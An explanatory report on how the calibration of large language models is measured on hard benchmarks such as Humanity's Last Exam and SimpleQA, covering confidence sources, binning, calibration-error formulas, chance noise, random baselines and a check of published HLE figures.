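# Measuring how well calibrated frontier AI models are on very hard questions

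## What calibration is and why it is tested on hard questions

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right, and the same should hold at other confidence levels. Weather forecasts are tested the same way. Over many days with a 70% forecast of rain, it should rain on about 70% of them. This report covers large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They give right and wrong answers in the same fluent prose, but most will also state their confidence as a percentage when asked. If a model is calibrated, a reader can use that percentage to decide which answers to check.

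Calibration is a property of a group of answers, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model answers twenty questions, ten with 90% confidence and ten with 60%. The table shows three possible sets of results.

| | Right out of 10 at 90% | Right out of 10 at 60% | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 9 | 6 | 75% | 75% |
| Overconfident | 7 | 4 | 75% | 55% |
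| Reversed | 6 | 9 | 75% | 75% |

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy when that difference is positive, so the model in the middle row is overconfident by 20 percentage points. A negative difference is underconfidence. The model in the bottom row has a mean confidence equal to its accuracy, yet it is 30 points overconfident on one set of ten and 30 points underconfident on the other. The scoring notes on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a public leaderboard, describe a well-calibrated model as one whose average confidence is close to its accuracy. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the model in the bottom row meets it even though its 90% confidence would mislead anyone who relied on it.

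Researchers group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare confidence with accuracy in each bin. The calibration error summarizes the gaps between confidence and accuracy as one number. Each bin needs far more than ten answers, because even a perfectly calibrated model that is 90% confident in each of ten answers would get exactly nine right only about 39% of the time.

### Reading a plot of accuracy against confidence

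The usual calibration plot has confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. Confidence equals accuracy along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The overconfident model in the table has one point at 60% confidence and 40% accuracy and another at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, both 20 percentage points below the diagonal.

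The slope of the points matters as well as their height. In that example, accuracy rises with confidence, so the answers given with higher confidence are more likely to be right, even though both confidence levels are too high. If the points formed a flat line, confidence would carry no information about which answers were right. The reversed model's points would slope downwards, and a reader who took its confidence at face value would be worse off than one who had no confidence levels to go on.

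It also helps to know how many answers each point on the curve represents. If a model states 95% confidence in nearly every answer, one point at the right-hand edge represents almost the whole test, and the rest of the curve may be based on only a few answers.

### Accuracy and discrimination

A model can be well calibrated and know very little. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly and gives 5% confidence each time is as well calibrated as one that answers 95% correctly and gives 95% confidence. Discrimination, a separate property, is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall.

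Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 30 right. Model A gives a confidence of 30% every time. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence matches its accuracy, but a reader can't use that confidence to tell which answers are right. Model B gives 99% on each of its 30 right answers and 90% on each of its 70 wrong ones. Its mean confidence is 92.7%, so it is overconfident by almost 63 points, but it ranks its answers perfectly because every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

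The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and model B scores 1, the maximum. Which model is more useful depends on the reader. Someone who takes the stated confidence literally will do badly with model B. Someone with a record of its past answers could learn to accept answers given at 99% and reject those given at 90%, and would then keep every right answer and no wrong ones. A similar record for model A would not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because model A gives every answer the same confidence.

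Hard questions make these differences easier to see. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer looks well calibrated on a test where it gets 93% right, because it is overconfident by only 2 points. On a test where it gets 10% right, it is overconfident by 85 points, which shows that its stated confidence does not respond to difficulty. Easy tests also produce few wrong answers to study, and many older tests have become easy. Leading models have scored above 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects that was once hard for them. Most work on the calibration of the strongest models now uses harder benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with recorded answers), and two of these appear repeatedly in the literature.

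### Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 expert-level questions in over a hundred subjects, with mathematics making up 41%. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the company Scale AI built it with nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, describes the test. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports, and another asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. Some 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest require a short exact answer. About 14% include an image. The model must write an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A second model,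 OpenAI's o3-mini, then marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the recorded one, under instructions not to attempt the problem itself. The organisers admitted only questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer correctly, which makes any calibration result harder to interpret. The highest accuracy on Scale Labs' leaderboard was 54.8% in late November 2026. The test also has newer versions, and a score on one version does not carry over to another. HLE-Rolling is a continually corrected edition. HLE-Diamond is a set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, which appears in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the rulebook of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis.

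SimpleQA tests memory for obscure facts with 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), the company hired people to browse the web and write the questions, and a second person then answered each one without seeing the first answer. OpenAI kept only the questions on which the two agreed. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a ChatGPT model compares each response with the recorded answer and grades it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One example asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The grader marks "Wout Weghorst" as correct and "I don't know" as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with a hedge, that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect,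 because the grader ignores hedging when an answer contradicts the record. When the benchmark came out, the best of the eight models in the paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly.

### The trend in earlier models

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) found that the probabilities question-answering models of the time gave to candidate answers did not closely match how often those answers were right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported that larger models were better calibrated, and that the largest were well calibrated.

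The team, at the AI company Anthropic, compared four models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and how many a model has is a rough measure of its size. The main evidence came from multiple-choice questions with lettered options, which the model had to answer with a letter. The team used all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large and varied collection, together with MMLU, two tests of logic and reading (LogiQA and QuALITY), and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions.

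A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. In these tests, the researchers read off the probabilities for "(A)", "(B)" and the other letters instead of having the model write a percentage. A probability of 0.8 on "(B)" counted as 80% confidence in that option. On BIG Bench, the gap between probability and accuracy shrank as models grew, and it shrank further when the prompt included five solved examples. Across the BIG Bench tasks, Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy on a task and its calibration. Large models were also well calibrated on LogiQA, which was difficult for them. If size improved calibration and difficulty did it little harm, it was reasonable to hope that much stronger systems would be calibrated on much harder questions.

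Other experiments in the same paper give reason for caution, because calibration depended heavily on the format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy fell, calibration became much worse, and even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. That option requires a model to judge whether any of the listed answers is right, rather than only compare them with one another, which is closer to answering an open question.

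The team also tested open questions. They had a model answer a trivia, arithmetic or programming problem, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Without solved examples in the prompt, these probabilities were poorly calibrated and tended to sit near 50%. With twenty examples, they became reasonably well calibrated. In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before seeing any answer, whether they would get a question right. The predictions were very well calibrated on new questions from the trivia set used in training. On other kinds of task they were often poorly calibrated, and mostly underconfident. The team also tried early on to have the models write this prediction as a percentage, but this brought no major gains and they set it aside.

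Most of these results come from models that had only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict text. The models the public uses are trained further, including with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. In a brief test, the team's RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened their probabilities largely fixed this on three evaluations. The researchers warned that heavier RLHF training might do damage that no such adjustment could undo. They also described their observations about trends in capability as "limited in power and scope".

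SimpleQA gave some support to the idea that larger models are better calibrated, using newer models and written percentages. Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's models for a best guess and a confidence in it. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini, which they took as consistent with the earlier work. Accuracy rose with confidence, but the points on their plot lay well below the diagonal, meaning the models were still overconfident. Because the large and small models were released at around the same time, the comparison also doesn't show whether each new generation is better calibrated than the one before.

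Extending the 2022 trend to 2026 models means changing several things at once. Confidence is now measured from percentages the models write, instead of from the probabilities they assign to answer letters. Open-ended questions have replaced most multiple-choice ones, and the models tested are assistants with extensive further training rather than pretrained models. Benchmark builders also now choose questions because strong models fail them. Any of these changes could raise or lower measured calibration even if models were no better or worse at telling what they know from what they don't. A fair test would use the same method on several generations of models, with questions that the newest models still often miss and that have reliable recorded answers.

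## Getting a confidence and a mark for every answer

Measuring calibration requires a confidence and a mark of right or wrong for each question. The HLE prompt from Scale Labs puts the confidence last, after the explanation and the answer. This order matters because a language model writes from beginning to end, so it has already written its explanation and answer when it gives the percentage.

The SimpleQA prompt from Wei and colleagues has no line for an explanation. Its request for a "best guess" discourages the model from abstaining, which would leave no answer to mark.

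### Extracting and marking the answer

HLE's judge, a version of o3-mini dated 31 January 2025, returns four fields: the final answer in the reply, the judge's reasoning, a yes or no for whether the answer is correct, and the confidence stated in the reply. It enters "None" for the final answer if the reply contains no exact one. It accepts a number within a small margin of error and marks an ambiguous answer wrong.

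SimpleQA and HLE treat close numerical answers differently. SimpleQA's grader requires a number to match the recorded one to its last significant figure, so for a recorded answer of 120k it accepts 115k and rejects 113k. HLE's instructions let the judge decide how large a margin of error to allow. Scale Labs warns that a different judge or judging prompt could change results slightly in such cases, and asks evaluators to document the judge and prompt they use.

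Wei and colleagues read 300 of their grader's decisions by hand and disagreed with two. That is reassuring for grading answers such as names and dates, but HLE answers can be harder to compare. In one published example, the judge had to apply a half-angle identity to see that two trigonometric expressions were equal.

The marking rule affects calibration as well as accuracy. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, first accepted any answer that contained the recorded answer or was contained in it, then required an exact match. The stricter rule lowered accuracy by 10.6 percentage points on average. The models' stated confidence was already above their accuracy and did not change, so their mean overconfidence rose by the same amount.

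### Missing and malformed replies

Some replies lack a confidence, an answer or both. HLE's judge is instructed to "put 100 if there is no confidence score available." Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run AI tests, includes the same instruction in its version of HLE.

On a hard test, counting a missing confidence as 100% can greatly increase the calibration error. Suppose a model gets 10% of 2,500 questions right and states 10% confidence each time, but leaves the confidence out of 125 replies. It is perfectly calibrated on the other 2,375. The 125 incomplete replies form a bin with 100% confidence and about 10% accuracy, a gap of 90 points. With each bin weighted by its size, the calibration error is √(0.05 × 90²), or about 20 points, all from 5% of the replies. A reply that breaks off before its last two lines adds even more error, because under these instructions it counts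 as a wrong answer given with 100% confidence.

Other researchers discard such replies. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, dropped malformed replies and then the fewer than 1% of questions that had no valid reply left. Kim and Kang also dropped unusable replies, losing about 10% of all replies in their worst case, often because a long answer hit the length limit before the model reached the confidence line. Discarding replies avoids the artificial 100% but can make a test easier, since the replies that run too long may well be answers to the hardest questions.

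### Three sources of confidence

Researchers commonly measure a model's confidence in one of three ways. They can ask the model to state its confidence. They can also use repeated sampling, asking the same question many times and taking the share of runs that give the most common answer. Or they can use the probability the model gave to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer, as Kadavath and colleagues did with the answer letters in multiple-choice questions.

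| Source | Cost per question | Available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One run | Yes |
| Repeated sampling | As many runs as there are samples | Yes |
| Token probabilities | One run | Only where the provider reveals them |

The access and computing requirements in the table follow *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026). Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the internal workings private. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* that closed reasoning models generally do not give access to the values used to calculate token probabilities. Reasoning models are trained to write out long working before they answer, so these probabilities would be hard to interpret anyway. Once the working ends with "so the total is 12", the model will almost certainly write 12, whether or not the working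 is sound.

Wei and colleagues measured confidence on SimpleQA by running each question 100 times at temperature 1 and counting how often the model gave its most common answer. Temperature sets how randomly the model chooses each token, and without randomness the runs would barely differ. For o1-preview, this frequency roughly matched accuracy, but stated confidence did not. The same method on HLE would take 250,000 runs, each with long reasoning. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) judged a hundredfold increase in computing prohibitive for hard reasoning tests. Scale Labs instead uses stated confidence, and runs HLE at temperature 0 where it can, which removes most of the randomness.

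These sources can disagree because they measure different things. A model that has absorbed a common misconception may give the same wrong answer in all 100 runs, which counts as 100% confidence, yet write 60% when asked how confident it is. The reverse can happen when a model knows a date but writes it in several ways. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by matching their text, so "12 March 1969" and "March 12, 1969" would count as different answers, lowering the measured confidence. Repeated sampling also gives each question a single score, as *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) points out, whereas stated confidence can differ from one reply to the next.

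Token probabilities depend on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured the probabilities. After the bare question, the answers had an average probability of 14.9% per token. After the original prompt, which had asked for a guess and a probability, the same answers averaged 73.2%. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. In 8 combinations, the change of text also changed whether token probabilities or stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error. These results help explain why earlier comparisons of the two measures reached opposite conclusions,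 but the figures may not carry over to frontier systems, because the models tested were small and did not write out any reasoning.

Stated confidence also did a poor job of distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones in the study. Kim and Kang replaced the model's own answer with another and had the model write only the probability. The correct answer received just 5.6 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The wrong answer received more in 22% of pairs, and the two received the same in 46%.

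Combining sources of confidence may be better than choosing between them. Del and colleagues tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, mostly multiple choice, and measured discrimination by AUROC. They averaged the share of runs that gave the most common answer and the mean confidence those runs stated in it. If two runs give the same answer with 90% and 80% confidence, the agreement is 100%, the mean confidence is 85% and the combined score is 92.5%.

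| | Stated confidence, 1 run | Stated confidence, 8 runs | Agreement, 8 runs | Combined, 2 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Other sciences | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Two runs with both signals beat eight runs with either one, so two runs may be enough to get much of the benefit of repeated sampling. These figures measure only how well the scores rank answers. A combined score of 92.5% doesn't necessarily mean a 92.5% chance of being right, because agreement between two runs can only be 50% or 100%.

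### A small change to the prompt

Han and colleagues at Scale AI investigated OpenAI's o3 because its calibration error on HLE was far below that of earlier models. They wanted to know whether o3 was better calibrated or just less confident about everything, so they also tested it on GSM8K, a set of simple arithmetic word problems that leading models almost always solve. A well-calibrated model should be close to 100% confident on these problems. They then repeated the test with a prompt that differed only in asking the model to explain its confidence score as well as its answer.

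| | Accuracy, usual prompt | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Accuracy, changed prompt | Mean confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 24 | 96.9% | 90% | 9 |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 3 | 96.9% | 99% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 4 | 96.3% | 100% | 4 |
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 4 | 93.3% | 100% | 4 |

With the usual prompt, o3 was underconfident by about 13 points on average. Its calibration error was much larger, at 24, because squaring the gaps gives extra weight to the answers with very low confidence. The changed prompt removed o3's scores between 0 and 50, and the error fell to 9. The other three models' errors did not move. (One figure for o1 must be a slip, since 100% confidence and 93.3% accuracy would give an error of almost 7. Han and colleagues describe accuracy as unaffected, so the 93.3% is probably the mistake.)

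o3 never gave the explanations it was asked for. The extra words changed its percentages without making it reflect as intended, and this experiment doesn't show why.

Calibration error therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. Even when every model gets the same prompt, the gap between models can change with the wording. On GSM8K, o3's error was 20 points higher than o3-mini's under one wording and 5 points higher under the other. Han and colleagues report results for the changed prompt only on these easy problems, so the size of the effect on HLE is unknown.

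Mei and colleagues found that the choice of prompt mattered less, making little difference to calibration when averaged over models. They compared a plain request, a request to think step by step, a request for a confidence at each step, and a request for five guesses with a confidence in each. However, the effect of asking for five guesses varied by model. It made Claude 3.7 Sonnet less accurate and worse calibrated, but the other three models had lower calibration errors with it.

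### Reasoning effort and self-review

Many reasoning models have a setting for how much working they write before answering. The main study of how this setting affects stated confidence is by Mei and colleagues (EACL 2026). They measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on SimpleQA and four multiple-choice sets: ARC-Challenge (school science), part of MMLU, StrategyQA (questions that need several implicit steps) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The models were generally overconfident, typically stating confidence above 85% even on the harder sets.

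Only Claude and o3-mini allowed enough control to compare low, medium and high effort. Averaged over those two models, the results depended on whether the extra effort produced more right answers:

- On GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort, and ECE fell by 5.5%.
- On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already fairly high, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose by much more. Long working is little help to a model that doesn't have the fact in memory.

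Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every effort level. From low to high effort, ECE on these rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks for their conclusion that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. Accuracy on those questions is zero by selection, so any increase in confidence counts as worse calibration, and the selection leaves out questions that extra effort turned from wrong to right. Across all five sets, average calibration improved with effort. More effort also generally helps on ConfidenceBench, a newer benchmark.

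Overconfidence grew where accuracy stalled, which is the finding most relevant to very hard questions. Accuracy can stall on HLE too. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, accuracy rose with output length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. The fall does not prove that longer output lowered accuracy, because models may write more on the questions that are hardest for them.

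The same study tested a self-review step with Claude, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. In a fresh session, the model received the question and the earlier working and answer. It then gave a new confidence in that answer, but could not change the answer. One version of the review prompt was neutral, a second asked the model to find flaws, and a third asked for flaws but withheld the original confidence. Averaged over the three models, ECE rose marginally with the neutral prompt and fell with both flaw-finding prompts, except on StrategyQA, where the third prompt raised it slightly.

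On a SimpleQA question about the year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra, the model answered 1961 with 75% confidence. The correct answer was 1969. Its confidence fell to 20% after a review identified the answer as a guess based on biographical details. Claude instead became more overconfident on review. On a chemistry question that both models got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% when it was asked to find flaws, while Claude's rose from 90% to 95% under all three versions of the review.

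Part of the improvement may come from lower confidence in general. All four models scored below 40% on SimpleQA, and an overconfident model that lowers all its confidence scores there will reduce its ECE, even if those scores don't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Measuring discrimination before and after the review would show whether the scores also became better at distinguishing them.

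### Settings to report with a score

A published calibration error is hard to compare with another unless both come with these settings:

- The full prompt and the temperature. Even Scale AI's published HLE prompts differ slightly: one has a line for the "chosen answer", another for a "succinct, final answer".
- The reasoning effort, preferably with a token budget. A label such as "high" has no common meaning across companies, and Mei and colleagues had to estimate a budget for Claude that would match OpenAI's levels.
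- The tools. With web search, a test of memory becomes partly a test of looking things up. Mei and colleagues told their models not to use the internet, and HLE's organisers removed questions that were easy to find by searching.
- The judge's exact version, its prompt and its tolerance for numerical differences.
- The number of runs per question and the way their confidences were combined. Until a correction in December 2025, the HLE test in Inspect Evals left confidence out when it combined repeated runs, so its calibration error was unreliable for such evaluations.
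- The number of missing or malformed replies at each effort level, and the rule for them. In the Princeton study the share of usable replies fell as effort rose, so a fixed rule can affect high-effort results more than low-effort ones.

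## Computing the calibration error and its margin of error

Once every answer has a confidence and a mark, computing the calibration error takes five steps. HLE's organisers use the root-mean-square version. Their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam*, says their code comes from *PixMix*, a 2022 paper on image classifiers by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks is also a senior author of HLE.

1. Sort the answers by stated confidence, from lowest to highest.
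2. Cut the sorted list into bins of about 100 answers. HLE's 2,500 questions make 25 bins.
3. In each bin, subtract the accuracy from the mean confidence. The result is the bin's gap.
4. Square the gaps and take their mean, weighting each bin by its share of all the answers.
5. Take the square root.

The calibration error is √(Σ w(C − A)²), where C is a bin's mean confidence, A is its accuracy, w is its share of the answers, and Σ is the sum over all bins. Two older papers on image classifiers, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) and *AugMix* (2019), use the same formula and bin size.

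Suppose a model answers 400 questions, which make four bins of 100.

| Bin | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | −10 | 100 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 20 | 400 |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 40 | 1,600 |
| 4 | 100% | 70% | 30 | 900 |

The mean of the squared gaps is 750, so the root-mean-square calibration error is √750, or 27.4 points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the mean of the gaps, ignoring their signs, which is (10 + 20 + 40 + 30) / 4, or 25 points. With the same bins, ECE is never larger than the root-mean-square error, and the two are equal only when every gap has the same size.

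### How the choice of formula and bins matters

Squaring gives large gaps extra weight, so it can change which model looks better calibrated. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich computed both the root-mean-square error and the mean absolute gap for four image classifiers. Half the test images belonged to none of the classifier's categories, so any answer to them was wrong. The classifier for photographs of house numbers had the worst root-mean-square error of the four, at 22.3 points, but the second-best mean absolute gap, at 10.9 points. The two figures differ so much because many of its gaps were small and a minority were huge.

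The two measures usually also bin answers differently. ECE, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) defines it, divides the confidence scale into a fixed number of bins, commonly fifteen of equal width. If a model nearly always states more than 90% confidence, almost all its answers fall into the top two bins and the others are nearly empty. HLE's method instead fixes the number of answers per bin, so every bin has enough answers for a usable accuracy figure.

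When models write their confidence, they tend to give round numbers, so bins of equal size can split up answers that have the same confidence. The calibration error then depends on which of those answers go into which bin. For example, 200 answers at 80% confidence, of which 160 are right, might fill two bins of 100. If each bin contains 80 right answers, both gaps are zero and so is the calibration error. If the first bin contains 100 right answers and the second 60, the gaps are −20 and 20 points and the error is 20 points, even though the answers and confidences are the same. Sorting code often leaves tied answers roughly in file order, so a file arranged by subject could produce such differences. Shuffling the answers before sorting removes the effect of file order but leaves some random variation. Putting all answers with the same confidence into one bin avoids the problem.

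### The lowest possible error

The calibration error cannot be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy over the whole test. The weighted mean of the gaps is exactly that difference, and the mean of a set of squares is never less than the square of the mean. More precisely:

calibration error² = (mean confidence − accuracy)² + variance of the gaps

In the example with 400 answers, mean confidence is 67.5% and accuracy is 47.5%, so the model is overconfident by 20 points on average. The gaps differ from this mean by −30, 0, 20 and 10, which gives a variance of 350. Adding the square of the mean, 400, gives the 750 found above.

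This split shows what kind of correction would help. If a model's gaps have no variance, subtracting a constant from its confidence would fix them, but a model with a large variance needs different corrections at different confidence levels. The split also gives a quick check on published results. If a table lists mean confidence and accuracy, the calibration error must be at least as large as the difference between them, apart from rounding.

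### The error due to chance

Even a perfectly calibrated model will not score zero. Suppose each of the 100 answers in a bin has a probability p of being right, and the model states exactly p. The number of right answers still varies by luck, like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. The variance of the bin's accuracy is p(1 − p)/100, which is also the expected squared gap between accuracy and confidence, because the confidence is p. At p = 0.5 the variance is 0.0025, and its square root is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. At p = 0.1 or 0.9 the square root is 3 points.

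A longer test does not lower this noise floor if the bins stay the same size. Increasing the test from 2,500 to 10,000 questions would increase the number of bins from 25 to 100, but each would be as noisy as before. Larger bins lower the floor. At p = 0.5, it is 2.5 points with 400 answers in each bin, and about 11 points for a test of 200 questions in ten bins of 20.

However, larger bins lose detail as they average away noise, a trade-off that *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* describes as unavoidable. The reversed model in the opening section, for instance, would have a gap of zero if all twenty of its answers were in one bin, although it was off by 30 points at both of its confidence levels. The paper recommends a method without bins, which sorts the answers by confidence and keeps a running total of the differences between outcome and confidence. If the total climbs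 or falls steadily over some range of confidence, the model is miscalibrated there.

Chance also raises the measured error of a miscalibrated model. In each bin, the expected squared gap is approximately the true squared gap plus A(1 − A)/n, where n is the number of answers in the bin. Chance can shrink the gap in a single bin, but the estimate is biased upwards. This bias hardly matters for a very overconfident model, since a true error of 80 points with 3 points of noise becomes √(80² + 3²), or 80.06. For a well-calibrated model, noise can make up most of the squared error. With 4 points of noise, true errors of 1 and 3 points become about 4.1 and 5.0, so the better model looks much worse than it is.

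In an experiment in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the noise shrank in line with this formula. The experiment corrected a model's confidence with histogram binning, which replaces the confidence in each bin with the accuracy measured there on a sample. The remaining error comes largely from chance variation in that sample. With ten bins, doubling the sample from 1,000 to 2,000 answers reduced the squared calibration error by a factor of 2.00 ± 0.06.

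The size of the noise is predictable, so we can subtract it. A correction from weather forecasting does this by subtracting A(1 − A)/(n − 1) from each squared gap before averaging. In the example with 400 answers, it lowers the calibration error from 27.4 to 27.0 points. For a well-calibrated model, the corrected mean can fall below zero, in which case researchers usually report an error of zero.

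### Scores for confidence that carries no information

A calibration error of 40 points is hard to judge without a baseline. Han and colleagues created one by keeping a model's answers and replacing each stated confidence with a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. They argued that a model should beat this baseline before its score counts as evidence of good calibration.

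The baseline is the calibration error expected when confidence is drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, and it depends only on the accuracy, a. Random confidence is unrelated to whether an answer is right, so every bin has an accuracy of about a. The mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy is then the variance of the confidence, 1/12, plus the squared difference between its mean, 1/2, and a. The baseline is the square root of that sum, or about √(1/12 + (1/2 − a)²).

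A model that always states 100% confidence has a gap of 1 − a in every bin, so its calibration error is 1 − a. A model that always states its overall accuracy has no calibration error except what chance adds. The table compares all three in percentage points, for bins of 100. The last two columns leave out the small amount added by chance.

| Accuracy | Always states its accuracy | Random confidence | Always states 100% |
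|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 53 | 95 |
| 20% | 4 | 42 | 80 |
| 50% | 5 | 29 | 50 |
| 67% | 5 | 33 | 33 |
| 80% | 4 | 42 | 20 |
| 95% | 2 | 53 | 5 |

None of these strategies helps a reader tell right answers from wrong ones, yet their scores range from 2 to 95. On hard tests, random confidence does far better than constant certainty. The order reverses when accuracy passes two thirds. Beating the random baseline is also weak evidence on a hard test, because a model can do it by stating a low confidence for everything. (OpenAI's o3 beat it on HLE by only 2 points.)

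A falling calibration error doesn't show that newer models judge their own answers better, unless it falls by more than their higher accuracy alone would cause. For example, a model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of 95 points at 5% accuracy and 50 points at 50% accuracy, but its confidence is equally uninformative in both cases.

### Checking the published HLE figures

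Han and colleagues published the accuracy, mean confidence, calibration error and random baseline of four OpenAI models on HLE, so their results can be checked against these formulas. For o1, accuracy was 8.0% and mean confidence was 93%, so its calibration error must be at least 85 points. The published figure is 83. At that accuracy, random confidence should give a calibration error of about 51 points, but the published baseline is 45. The other three models show the same pattern.

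| | Lowest possible error | Published error | Random baseline, formula | Random baseline, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.0 | 83 | 51 | 45 |
| o3-mini | 82.6 | 80 | 47 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 58.9 | 57 | 43 | 39 |
| o3 | 34.7 | 34 | 41 | 36 |

Rounding could explain the small discrepancy in o3's own error, but not the others. Random variation in the drawn numbers would typically move o1's baseline by about half a point, far less than the six-point discrepancy. Missing confidences can't explain the baseline discrepancies, because every answer in the baselines received a random number.

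Leaving the last bin out of the calculation would explain the pattern. That bin contains the answers with the highest confidence, which on a hard test usually have the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy. If the code skips it but still divides by the total number of answers, every result comes out too low. If o1 had stated 93% confidence every time, leaving out one of 25 bins would lower its error from 85 to 83.

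The random baselines allow a closer test. When the number of answers is not a multiple of 100, the leftover answers usually join the last bin, which can then hold 100 to 199 answers. If the calculation left out this last bin, o1's random baseline would be about 48 if the bin held 100 answers and about 44.5 if it held 199. The published baseline of 45 lies between these values, and those of the other three models also lie within their corresponding ranges.

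*AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), which tests whether models stand by true statements when a user disputes them, prints its code for this type of calibration error in full. The code sorts the answers by confidence, cuts them into bins of 50, and extends the last bin to take in any leftover answers. It then adds up the squared gaps of every bin, including the last. It drops answers without a confidence, whereas HLE's judge enters 100% for them. A sum over all the bins could not have given 83 for o1's answers.

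HLE's calculation appears to skip the last bin, but this is inferred from the published results. Checking whether the loop in HLE's open-source code stops one bin early would settle it. If it does, the published errors are too low by about 2 to 4% for a model that gives nearly the same confidence every time, and by more for a model whose confidence varies widely. For example, skipping the last bin lowers o3's random baseline from 41 points to 36.

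Omitting the last bin can lower the calibration error much more when the problem is concentrated among the most confident answers. In the earlier example of a calibrated model with 125 missing confidences, the calibration error is about 19 points when all bins of 100 are included. It is about 5 points without the last bin, which would contain 100 of the replies with missing confidences.

### The Brier score

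A model can get a low calibration error by giving every answer a confidence equal to the model's overall accuracy. A low Brier score is harder to get, because the score compares the confidence in each answer with whether that answer was right. It is the mean of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. An answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

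If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected Brier score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². Lower scores are better, and the expected score is lowest when c = p, so a model does best on average by stating the true probability that its answer is right.

*AugMix* gives the split of the Brier score into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error² + refinement

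Refinement is the mean of A(1 − A) over all confidence levels, where A is the accuracy at each level. It is zero when every level contains only right answers or only wrong ones, and highest when accuracy is the same at every level. Refinement therefore reflects discrimination, but unlike AUROC, it also depends on how many answers are right. The equation uses the calibration error as a fraction, so 20 points is 0.2. With real bins the equation is only approximate, because confidence varies within a bin.

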